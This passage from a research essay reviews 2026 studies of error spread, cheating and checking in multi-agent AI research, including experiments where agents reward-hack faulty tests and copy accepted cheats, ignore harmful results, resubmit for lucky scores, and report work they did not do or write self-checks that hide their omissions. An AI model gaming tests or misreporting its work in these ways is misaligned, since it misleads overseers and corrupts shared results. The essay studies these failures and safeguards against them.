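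Agents can also miss an error because each assumes the error is outside its job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases. The business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500.

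No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget allowed treatment for at most 14. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the two weakest.

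The agents could run code, so any of them could have tested the finished program. But agents in teams were less likely to check how the whole system behaved. When they did see a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's responsibility. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable solution was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anybody's code.

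This isn't direct evidence about wrong results, because a program that treats fewer patients also costs less. But somebody in a research collective also has to check how separate changes work together. In a team of nine, one agent doing this takes a modest share of the team's effort. Among thousands, a single checker would become a bottleneck like Cursor's integrator, unless each part of the project had its own checker.

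More capable models may not solve this problem. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another, so a company can't use tests of a single agent to predict how a team will behave.

### When an error spreads like a disease

Whether errors take up a fixed or a growing share of a group's work depends partly on how far each error spreads. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes experiments that put a false statement into the instructions of the first agent in a team and recorded what share of the agents adopted it. In teams that worked as a chain, the error moved one step at a time. The paper's model has a threshold, similar to the one in epidemics, below which an error dies out and above which a single error can spread quickly.

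Some invented numbers show why the threshold matters. Let R be the average number of agents that adopt an error directly from each agent that has it. If R is 0.5, each error reaches two agents on average, including the one that made it, whether the collective has 100 agents or 100,000. The share of work lost to errors is therefore the same at either size. If R is 2, the simplest model of an epidemic predicts that an error that doesn't die out early will eventually reach about 80 percent of the collective, which is 80 agents out of 100 or 80,000 out of 100,000. A larger collective also makes more errors, and each one does more damage on average, so the share of work lost would rise with size.

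R depends on how many agents read each result and how likely each reader is to adopt it, and both can change. For example, a collective could limit how many agents use a result before somebody has checked it, and agents that check what they read are less likely to pass errors on.

### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

The largest experiments on how behaviour spreads between agents that do real tasks are about reward hacking, a form of cheating in which an agent passes an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task properly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, though this total counts an agent again in each round it plays, and at most 256 agents worked together at once.

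Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could run the tests itself, so it had a good chance of discovering that one was faulty. It could then submit an honest attempt that failed, report the problem, or cheat.

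Most agents were honest when they worked alone. In the first experiment, only 7 percent of them cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. After seeing a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated, 64 that were always honest, and 191 agents that were free to choose. On one programming problem, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents said nothing. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This comparison isn't randomised, but cheats also spread in the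 experiments that changed only what an agent saw in the record.

The planted cheater didn't start most of the cheating. In the first round, 11 percent of the free agents cheated, but only the planted cheater's six neighbours, about 3 percent of the free agents, could see its code. The other cheaters must have worked out the trick themselves, and seeing honest programs fail may have encouraged them. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

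On the other programming problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, although each network also had a planted cheater. So whether a cheat spreads can depend entirely on the task, and the network results cover only two.

### Why the number of readers matters more than the number of agents

Vaid compared group sizes directly only once. When the record was empty, none of the 155 agents in teams of seven cheated, and two of the 159 agents in teams of 256 did. Being in a large group did not by itself make agents behave worse.

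The networks can't show what would happen with more agents, but their layout suggests how far a cheat could spread. In half the designs, agents sat on a grid and could see only their immediate neighbors. A cheat can move one step per round on such a grid, so it can reach at most 60 other agents in four rounds. That is almost a quarter of a network of 256, but only 0.2 percent of a network of 25,600. If all the agents read one shared record, a single accepted cheat could reach all of them in one round, whatever the size of the group.

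This supports the earlier point that the fourth premise depends on how much agents rely on each other. A research collective would probably have both kinds of connection. Most agents would read the work of a few others on the same topic, but all would use the same code library and list of best results. Errors in these shared parts are the ones that could do more damage as the collective grows.

### What stopped the cheating

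Agents were more likely to copy a cheat if the system had accepted it. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied a cheat that the record listed as accepted. This fell to 68 percent when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision.

Rejecting cheats from the start helped more. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats (0.6 percent). Even so, 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. Vaid concludes that catching a cheat isn't enough once others have seen it. But a reviewer this good would still make a large difference to whether errors accumulate. If it caught the copies as reliably as the originals, hardly any would enter the store of accepted results. Agents would waste time cheating, but others would rarely build on the cheats.

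Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, particularly early on. In the networks, warnings held the cheating rate to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them. In teams that had seen one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

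The habit carried over to new problems mostly within the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Replacing agents regularly might limit how long a bad habit lasts, although it wouldn't remove the cheat from the shared record.

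Results also differed widely between models. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So agents can share their work without copying cheats. A collective of one model could do very well or very badly, because all its members would tend to react in the same way.

The agents copied the cheat despite instructions that it was wrong, because it was the only way to pass. By contrast, an agent that adopts a false result by honest mistake usually believes it, so it has no reason to hesitate, but it also has no reason to keep the result if a better test shows that it is wrong. The study also didn't measure how much correct work the groups produced, and acceptance couldn't serve as a measure because every correct program failed the faulty test.

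### Cascades among up to 512 agents

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents working on tasks from existing tests of question answering, coding and planning. Larger groups got more work. They recorded more than 1.5 million interactions, in which agents handed out subtasks, revised or contradicted a claim, or merged several claims into one. The researchers call everything that follows from one original claim a cascade.

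Most cascades were small, but a few were enormous. Their sizes roughly followed a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, up to a cutoff. The largest cascades were bigger in larger groups. Claims that attracted attention early went on to attract more, and a small group of agents did a large part of the work.

If errors spread in the same way, a few large incidents would do most of the damage, but the share of work lost would not necessarily grow with the number of agents. With an exponent of 2.5 and no cutoff, ten times as many cascades make the largest one about 4.6 times as big, so its share of all activity falls by about half. The average size stays the same. Losses would then be roughly proportional to the number of agents, though the loss in any given week could be far from the average. The share of work lost would rise only if typical cascades also got larger as the group grew.

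Another of their findings, more worrying for large collectives, is that as groups grew, agents started and disputed more and more lines of reasoning, but merging didn't keep pace. A growing share of the activity in large cascades was repetition or unresolved disagreement, which would lower the parallelization exponent λ even if every claim were true. Success rates improved when the system detected cascades with many branches and few merges and prompted agents to combine the branches, so part of the loss came from how the group worked, which the designers could change.

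The study counted interactions rather than mistakes, so a large cascade might be a valuable discovery that many agents developed or a false claim that wasted their time. A contradiction could be a correction or a new error.

### How far the results carry over to research

The experiments differ in whether agents could test what they were told, and in what the experimenters compared between groups of different sizes.

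| Study | Agents working together | Task | Could agents test claims? | What the study compared across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1 to 9 | Office, software, web and game tasks | Yes, in the software tasks | Success with a fixed budget |
| Yadav and colleagues | 10 and 20 | Exchanging information | They rarely needed to | Completed tasks |
| Yu and colleagues | A few | Questions about several articles | Mainly by reasoning | No comparison of team sizes |
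| Srinivasan and colleagues | 9 | Building programs, writing proposals | Yes, for the programs | One agent against nine |
| Vaid | Up to 256 | Programming with a faulty test | Yes, but one test was wrong | Cheating in teams of 7 and 256 |
| Venkatesh and Cui | 8 to 512 | Questions, coding and planning | They had tools and could dispute claims | Patterns of interaction |

Experiments based on conversation carry over least to AI research. An agent that reads a false statement about a film director and has nothing to check it against can only trust it or guess, whereas a researcher who doubts a result can often rerun the experiment. Errors would probably spread less easily among agents that do AI research than in question-answering teams, at least when the experiments are small enough to repeat.

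Being able to run a test isn't enough, however. Vaid's agents could run the tests whenever they liked, but the faulty one still led many of them to cheat because passing it counted as success. AI research often defines success by a test too. If a collective keeps whichever training recipe scores highest on a benchmark, agents are rewarded for exploiting any flaw in the benchmark, and other agents can learn the exploit from the accepted recipes. Of these results, Vaid's finding about accepted cheats probably applies best to AI research, as long as the models used tend to copy cheats.

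Short tasks bias estimates of the harm from errors in both directions. They end before a wrong result can fail in later work, which is how researchers discover many errors, but also before agents can build months of work on it. The spread of an error over five rounds is therefore a poor predictor of how much work it would eventually invalidate.

Planted errors also show only how far an error spreads once it exists, not how often agents would make one like it. An error that half of all readers adopt does little harm if it appears once in a million results. Experimenters also choose errors that are neither obvious nor impossible to detect, and real errors may be easier or harder to notice.

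The experiments strongly support the premise that agents build on each other's mistakes, and show that coordinators, early warnings and reviewers can prevent much of the damage in small groups. There is much weaker evidence that the loss from errors grows with group size. Output per agent fell in most of the teams that Yadav and colleagues doubled, but mainly for reasons other than errors. The cascade study found that merging lagged behind in larger groups, but it didn't measure how many claims were wrong. None of these experiments found a ceiling caused by errors, but they couldn't have ruled one out, because a loss too small to notice among 20 agents could still dominate among 200,000.

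## What happened when AI agents did research together

The experiments on teams and simulated populations gave agents short tasks that somebody else had designed. In 2026, groups of agents also worked on research projects for days or weeks, and their code, data and messages show how real errors arose and who caught them. Only one of these projects compared teams of different sizes on the same task, and its largest team had 14 agents.

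### A society of 936 agents

The largest project is the 936-agent study mentioned earlier, *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026). Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for research papers, led the work. Maier describes the results in detail. People at 35 laboratories chose the topics, set up the hardware and set the budgets, but they weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents posted their studies to a shared server and talked in 229 chat rooms they had created.

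Some of this community's habits kept errors down. In the first laboratory, agents publicly corrected themselves 32 times, often within hours of announcing a result. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often, so authors had less reason to exaggerate. Only 22.6 percent of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Agents also audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested.

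An audit of this kind can show that a paper reports the experiment's output correctly, but not that the experiment measured the right thing. One agent reported an accuracy of 91.7 percent and later discovered that the answers to the benchmark had leaked into its experiment. Without the leak, the accuracy was 64.6 percent and the result was no longer statistically significant. The audit would not have caught this error, because recomputing the original figure from the saved files would have given 91.7 percent again.

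### Referees that read the paper and referees that ran the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as editors and referees. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents each.

Referees that saw only a paper's text were poor judges of whether it was sound. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the limitation was now stated openly. If half of all submissions were broken, an objection from such a referee would raise the chance that a paper was broken from 50 percent to only 52 percent.

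The editor agent found a better way to review submissions by accident. When the journal's referees ran out of credits and stopped working, it read the code of three waiting submissions itself and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key when it was supposed to verify answers. Another gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor posted a warning, and 100 seconds later the agent with the leaked benchmark answers checked its own submission and withdrew it.

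A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's headline conclusion when tested, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Several criticisms may concern the same paper, so these figures don't show what share of the papers was wrong. They do show that referees' criticisms are worth testing, even when their verdicts are unreliable. A collective could use referees that need little computing power to decide what to test, and save the rest for the tests.

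That would miss flaws that no referee suspected. Many of the society's agents ran on models from the same families, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots. Torres describes MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents in which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam has tried to reduce this problem. Its review panels combine models from different families where possible, and agents earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate.

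### Correct numbers and wrong conclusions

The society's agents were better at reporting numbers than at interpreting them. In 68 percent of the 552 abstracts with null results, agents treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof of no effect. The journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

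Misreading null results could do a lot of damage in a group of agents. Suppose a new training method works, but an agent tests it in an experiment so small that it has only a 40 percent chance of detecting the benefit. If the agent finds no benefit and reports that the method doesn't work, the others will leave the method alone, and nobody will run the larger experiment that would have shown the benefit. A false positive, by contrast, may be discovered when another agent tries to use the method and it fails.

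In a blind comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched preprints by people. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for how well their claims fit the evidence, and 0.3 to 0.4 points lower for novelty and significance. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the agents' whole advantage came from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human ones. The two Gemini models also read only the text, and all 21 text-only judges tested in the study failed a basic check involving papers with scrambled words.

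A second comparison covered continual learning, the agents' largest line of research, which tries to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers on the subject, 76 percent proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11 percent of 125 agent studies. The human papers had all passed review at major conferences, so some gap was to be expected. Still, most of the agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built themselves.

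### What shallow citation chains imply

Errors compound only when agents build on one another's results, and the society's agents seldom built long lines of work. Their citation chains, in which one study cites a second that cites a third, were no deeper than in a random baseline. This may be partly because the agents used many separate test environments, and a diagnosis that applies only to its author's setup is of little use to others.

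Short chains limit the damage from each mistake. If each study has a 90 percent chance of being right on its own, the earlier formula p^n gives the last study in a chain of three a 73 percent chance of being right, and the last in a chain of ten a 35 percent chance.

The society's results therefore don't show how much errors would slow a group of agents making rapid progress. Most mistakes probably stayed within one study, which would make the loss roughly proportional to the number of agents. But the agents also gained little from one another's discoveries. A company that wants agents to improve its models needs longer chains of studies that build on one another, because each new training recipe starts from the last one that worked.

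Agents also influence each other in ways that citations don't record. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. If a faulty test had produced that leader's score, the error would have redirected many agents without appearing in the citations.

The number of agents changed as the study grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. But the laboratories also worked in different ways, and the first one had its replication process, so the weaker scores of the later laboratories are not evidence that quality falls as a community grows.

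Other designers have tried to encourage longer chains. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, an environment where agents submit papers to an automatic reviewer and can read, cite and extend the accepted ones. The reviewer's false-positive rate matters much more in such a system than it did in the society, because later agents treat accepted papers as their literature.

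### Teams with one score to improve

Agents build on each other far more when they share a measurable goal. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of nine agents that try to improve a single program, such as one that trains a small language model. Three agents analyse past results and propose experiments, the other six run them, and no agent is in charge. They all work from the best version so far, called the "champion", and share a forum, a log of every experiment and lists of dead ends.

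Because everyone starts from the champion, a wrong choice of champion affects the whole team. Gao and colleagues call this "champion pollution". Training the same program twice gives slightly different scores, so a useless change can look like an improvement. If it becomes the champion, later changes have to beat its lucky score, and the team may reject real improvements.

Their safeguard uses the standard deviation of the scores from repeated runs of the same program. If a change beats the champion by more than two standard deviations, the team accepts it. If it wins by less, an agent runs it again with a different random seed, and the team accepts it only if it wins again. Suppose a change actually makes the program worse by one standard deviation, and the champion's recorded score is accurate. A team that accepted every apparent improvement would adopt this change 16 percent of the time.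 With the safeguard, that falls to 2.6 percent, and the only extra work is a second run for narrow wins.

On the language model task, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a score that a single agent reached after 65. The single agent later caught up, and its result after 83 experiments was as good as the team's after 71. But when both started from a champion the team had already improved, the team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100.

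Gao and colleagues also tested the nine agents when they couldn't see each other's results or comments. The separated agents did worse on all four tasks. On the language model task, their improvement was about a quarter smaller than the full team's. Each version of the team ran only once, but the gap on this task was several times larger than the usual variation between runs. So with nine agents and a fairly reliable score, the benefit of sharing results was greater than any harm from sharing mistakes.

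### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied a similar system to AI safety, using teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to reduce one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in a small language model. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, tested each one with about 30 minutes of training, and posted the results and code to a shared forum and leaderboard.

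Several safeguards kept bad results off the leaderboard. An agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any result, and a monitor compared that description with the code. A separate program did the scoring, so agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also hid one benchmark from the agents. For all ten kinds of bad behaviour, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark too.

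Cheating was rare and mostly unsuccessful. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

A team can also overestimate its best result when all its agents are honest, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. For each kind of behaviour, the Claude agents reported the best of about 150 results. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. With 15,000 methods, it would be about 3.9. Testing a hundred times as many methods would therefore increase the exaggeration by only about 50%, and a fresh test of the winning method removes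 it on average. This kind of error grows with the number of agents, but far too slowly to cap how much they can speed up AI progress.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people, using 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The agents found a better method on all seven problems that the ideas addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point made no difference.

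In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it brought the model's safety score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. A model improving a stronger one is close to what a fast takeoff would require, but the score covers only the ten behaviours and does not measure whether the model became more capable.

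Sharing results also seemed to help here. A team working on sycophancy closed 23.3 percent of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1 percent without it, though each figure comes from a single run. The agents also tended to settle on the same approach, with 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy using one basic technique. Chen and colleagues found no link between how varied the ideas were and how fast the scores improved.

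The researchers didn't vary the number of agents in a controlled way. Some runs used 12 agents instead of five, but on larger models and with a different scoring method. The results also depend on having tests that the researchers trust. When agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, their gains didn't carry over to other tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research has no such tests, and that automated research could then produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The agents' success on problems that do have such tests is weak evidence against that worry.

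### Teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14

Gao and colleagues compared team sizes by running *AutoScientists* with 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks: predicting whether a drug blocks a channel in the heart, predicting how mutations affect the way the coronavirus spike protein binds to human cells, and training a small language model.

| Agents | Drug task (higher is better) | Spike protein task (higher is better) | Language model task (lower is better) |
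|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.9777 |
| 4 | 0.803 | 0.835 | 0.9778 |
| 9 | 0.867 | 0.670 | 0.9777 |
| 14 | 0.843 | 0.506 | 0.9821 |

The team of 14 agents did not score highest on any task. On the drug task, its score was within the range of repeated runs with nine agents, so the drop there may be due to chance. On the other two tasks, the drop was larger than the variation between runs would suggest. The spike protein results resemble the curve predicted by the universal scalability law. A single agent scored 0.593, two agents scored highest, and scores fell steadily as more agents were added.

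However, larger teams didn't get more computing power for experiments. Like Kim and colleagues' study, which fixed the reasoning budget, this tests whether dividing the same resources among more agents helps. It is a fair model of a company that has plenty of AI labour but few chips, but not of one that can expand both.

It's also unclear from the comparison why the largest team did worse. On the language model task, it accepted 15 changes in 50 experiments and the pair of agents accepted 11 in 51, but the larger team ended up with a worse program. Its changes may have been real but minor improvements, or some may have been lucky results that got past the safeguard. Gao and colleagues list duplicate proposals, rediscovered dead ends and rising communication overhead as signs that a team is too large, though all of these can occur without any agent being wrong. To find out how much errors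 contributed, they could rerun every accepted change several times and see whether the larger team adopted more false improvements.

A larger team can still be faster if it has enough chips. Gao and colleagues project that two agents working in parallel would need about 26 rounds of work on the language model task, four agents about ten, and nine agents about eight, with nearly identical final scores. Going from two agents to four would make the team 2.6 times as fast, but going from four to nine would make it only 1.25 times as fast. These figures come from one run per team size, so they are too noisy to estimate the parallelization exponent λ, but researchers could estimate it by repeating the runs many times.

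### Papers by agents that worked alone

Researchers have also examined papers that single agents wrote from start to finish. These studies show how often an agent would add something false to a collective's shared results if nobody checked its work. They don't vary the number of agents, so they can't show a limit on scale.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first conference where AI agents were both the main authors and reviewers, with people as co-authors and co-reviewers.

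Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, used a setup called ResearchArena to have three agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. An automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the average human submission to a leading machine-learning conference. But its scores barely separated good papers from bad. It gave the conference's accepted papers 5.59 and its rejected papers 5.34, while human reviewers had given them 6.54 and 5.02.

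Papers scored lower when reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues then checked all 117 papers by hand and found that the text contradicted the code or results in 5 percent of Codex's papers, 31 percent of Claude Code's and 77 percent of Kimi Code's. They judged that none of the papers would get into a top conference. Codex made few false claims partly because it attempted less, and 41 percent of its papers rested on experiments that were too small. Replacing Codex's single older chip with eight more powerful ones didn't raise its scores, so computing power wasn't what limited them.

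The models in that study date from early 2026. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on harder problems. Scientists with ties to US national laboratories each proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed what a successful one would have to contain. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, with no time limit, producing 135 papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed a check for honesty and accuracy. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 some numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 reported work that the agent hadn't done.

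Newer models made far fewer of these errors. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six models, including the older Claude Opus 5, never passed. A single failed item was enough to reject a paper, so GPT-6 Astra failed on four papers despite meeting 98 percent of the individual integrity conditions. If the loss from errors depends on the error rate, it could therefore shrink quickly as models improve, whether it reduces the speedup proportionally or caps it.

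GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which might have helped its own score. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from a different company regrade 30 of the papers. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers, so the figure of 114 failures depends a good deal on which model is judging.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found that agents rarely made numbers up. They checked 256 numerical claims by hand, and about four in five of the unsupported ones were real numbers from the wrong experiment, run or measure. For example, an agent might report one model's accuracy as another's. A simple check that looks for the number anywhere in the agent's files would miss 87 to 95 percent of these mistakes. But the right number may well be in the files too, so a collective that records which run produced each result could often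 correct the mistake without rerunning the experiment.

### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Agents that work alone also have to check their own work, and most do it badly. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that the agent had judged its own work too leniently in 58. In one of them, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the schedule. It then wrote a program to check that it had finished, but based the program on the same incomplete schedule, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete. The check contained the original mistake, as it did when the doubter in the invented collective reran the faulty scoring script.

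In 34 of the 64 attempts, the agent knew about a problem but didn't solve it. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol tried many times to improve its method, acknowledged that the method had missed its targets, and then wrote up the results instead of trying a different approach.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found the same weakness using what they call "shadow evaluations". They gave the central question of each of two AI papers that weren't yet public to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model fees. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

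More reviews would probably not have fixed these papers. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. Both agents had given up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

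The evidence from the shadow evaluations is limited because there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. However, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues used one main agent per project, so the study doesn't show whether a team would have done better. The original agent never started again from a different idea, but a team could have assigned a new agent to do so.

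In the earlier formula for the long-run share of wrong results, a / (a + b), b is the rate at which agents repair errors, not the rate at which they notice them. Suppose each agent in a chain spoils a correct result 1 percent of the time and notices half of the wrong results it receives. About 2 percent of results end up wrong if agents repair everything they notice, and about 17 percent if they repair only a tenth of it.

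## How reliable and how cheap automated checking is

How well a collective can catch errors depends on what it can check its work against. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof. An agent can check an experiment by rerunning the code and comparing the output with the paper. A research proposal may have only opinions to be checked against. These three types of check (formal proof, checks of data and code, and judgement) differ in how many errors they miss and how much they cost.

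### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Unless the kernel has a bug, it never accepts a proof with a logical error. It also gives the same result every time, so agents can't get a wrong proof into a shared store by submitting it repeatedly.

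An author could still cheat by adding an axiom that assumes the conclusion. To rule this out, reviewers have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. To guard against bugs in the kernel, they also check the proof with other, independently written kernels.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. The release on 20 November consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

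Checking the code took hours. Sutherland (2026) recorded that day's results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean's own kernel rechecked every module. An independent kernel accepted the full proof in just under 28 minutes, a rate of about 10,000 lines of the original code per second. The next day, after dozens of them had compiled the proof, the people who develop and use Lean certified it as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

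Less reliable checking could not have kept such a long proof free of errors. If reviewers had missed an error in one module in 10,000, and the theorem depended on every module, the whole proof would have had about a one in 40 million chance of being right.

The time needed to check a proof grows roughly in proportion to its length, and nobody has to compare each result with all the others. Checking this kind of work therefore takes little time, and that time grows only in proportion to the amount of work.

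Some groups already organise AI mathematics around Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its entire solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, into Lean. The Lean website describes Tau Ceti, a project that works much like a research collective. People set the goals, AI contributors write and review a shared library of mathematics, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

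### What people still have to check

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. The mathematicians Loeffler and Stoll had settled this for the Riemann hypothesis by adding a formal statement of it to Mathlib, Lean's main library, more than a year before anybody had a proof. They describe the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Two comparison programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

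Alpöge also proved a more general version, and the release supplied its own statements for it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains why each clause in those statements is necessary. Some of the functions have zeros on the edge of the region the hypothesis covers, so replacing "greater than 0" with "at least 0" would make the statement false.

That slip would have been harmless, because nobody could have proved the false statement. A slip that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of the weaker statement. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released a preprint whose main theorem puts the exponent of matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices. Torres notes that the theorem in the paper allows division, but the Lean version covers only calculations without it. This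 doesn't make the theorem wrong, but readers have to check the remaining step themselves.

The same problem occurs in software. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes agents that write rules about who may access what, and a formal checker that tests those rules against requirements a reviewer has approved. If the reviewer approves the wrong requirement, the checker will pass rules that meet it.

Still, people have very little to read. The statements take up twenty-odd lines, compared with 17 million lines of code, though they also rely on definitions in Mathlib. Nobody had to approve the thousands of intermediate results, because a misstated one would either fail to support the next step or be good enough for it anyway. In most other research, an error in an intermediate result can go unnoticed and affect all the work that builds on it.

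People also don't yet understand why the proof works. Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation, and Torres describes a group of mathematicians organising to extract one. Agents can safely use a theorem without understanding its proof, but they can't adapt the proof's method to new problems until they or someone else works out what it is.

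### Finding planted errors in economics papers

Most research makes claims about data, which a kernel can't check. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) provides the best measurements of how well AI checks such claims. Between January and April 2026, their project used AI to write 1,000 economics papers, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax or a subsidy. Having people read them all would have cost too much, so they needed an automated checker and a way to tell whether it worked.

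They first drew up CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a list of the kinds of error such papers can contain. Then they tested 80 combinations of model and settings on papers with planted errors, measuring how many errors each combination found and how much it cost.

The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had found around 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about 83 percent, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year, and the lowest price for finding a fifth of them fell by a factor of more than 400 in eight months.

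The 99 percent figure is for papers with one planted error, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall drops when a paper contains several. This matters little if a collective only needs to reject bad papers, since finding one serious error is enough. Repairing a paper is harder because the checker has to find every error. If a paper had 42 errors and a checker had a 99 percent chance of finding each one, it would miss at least one 34 percent of the time.

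The models' confidence scores were also poorly calibrated, so a collective can't rely on them to send only the most doubtful papers to a small human staff.

### False alarms

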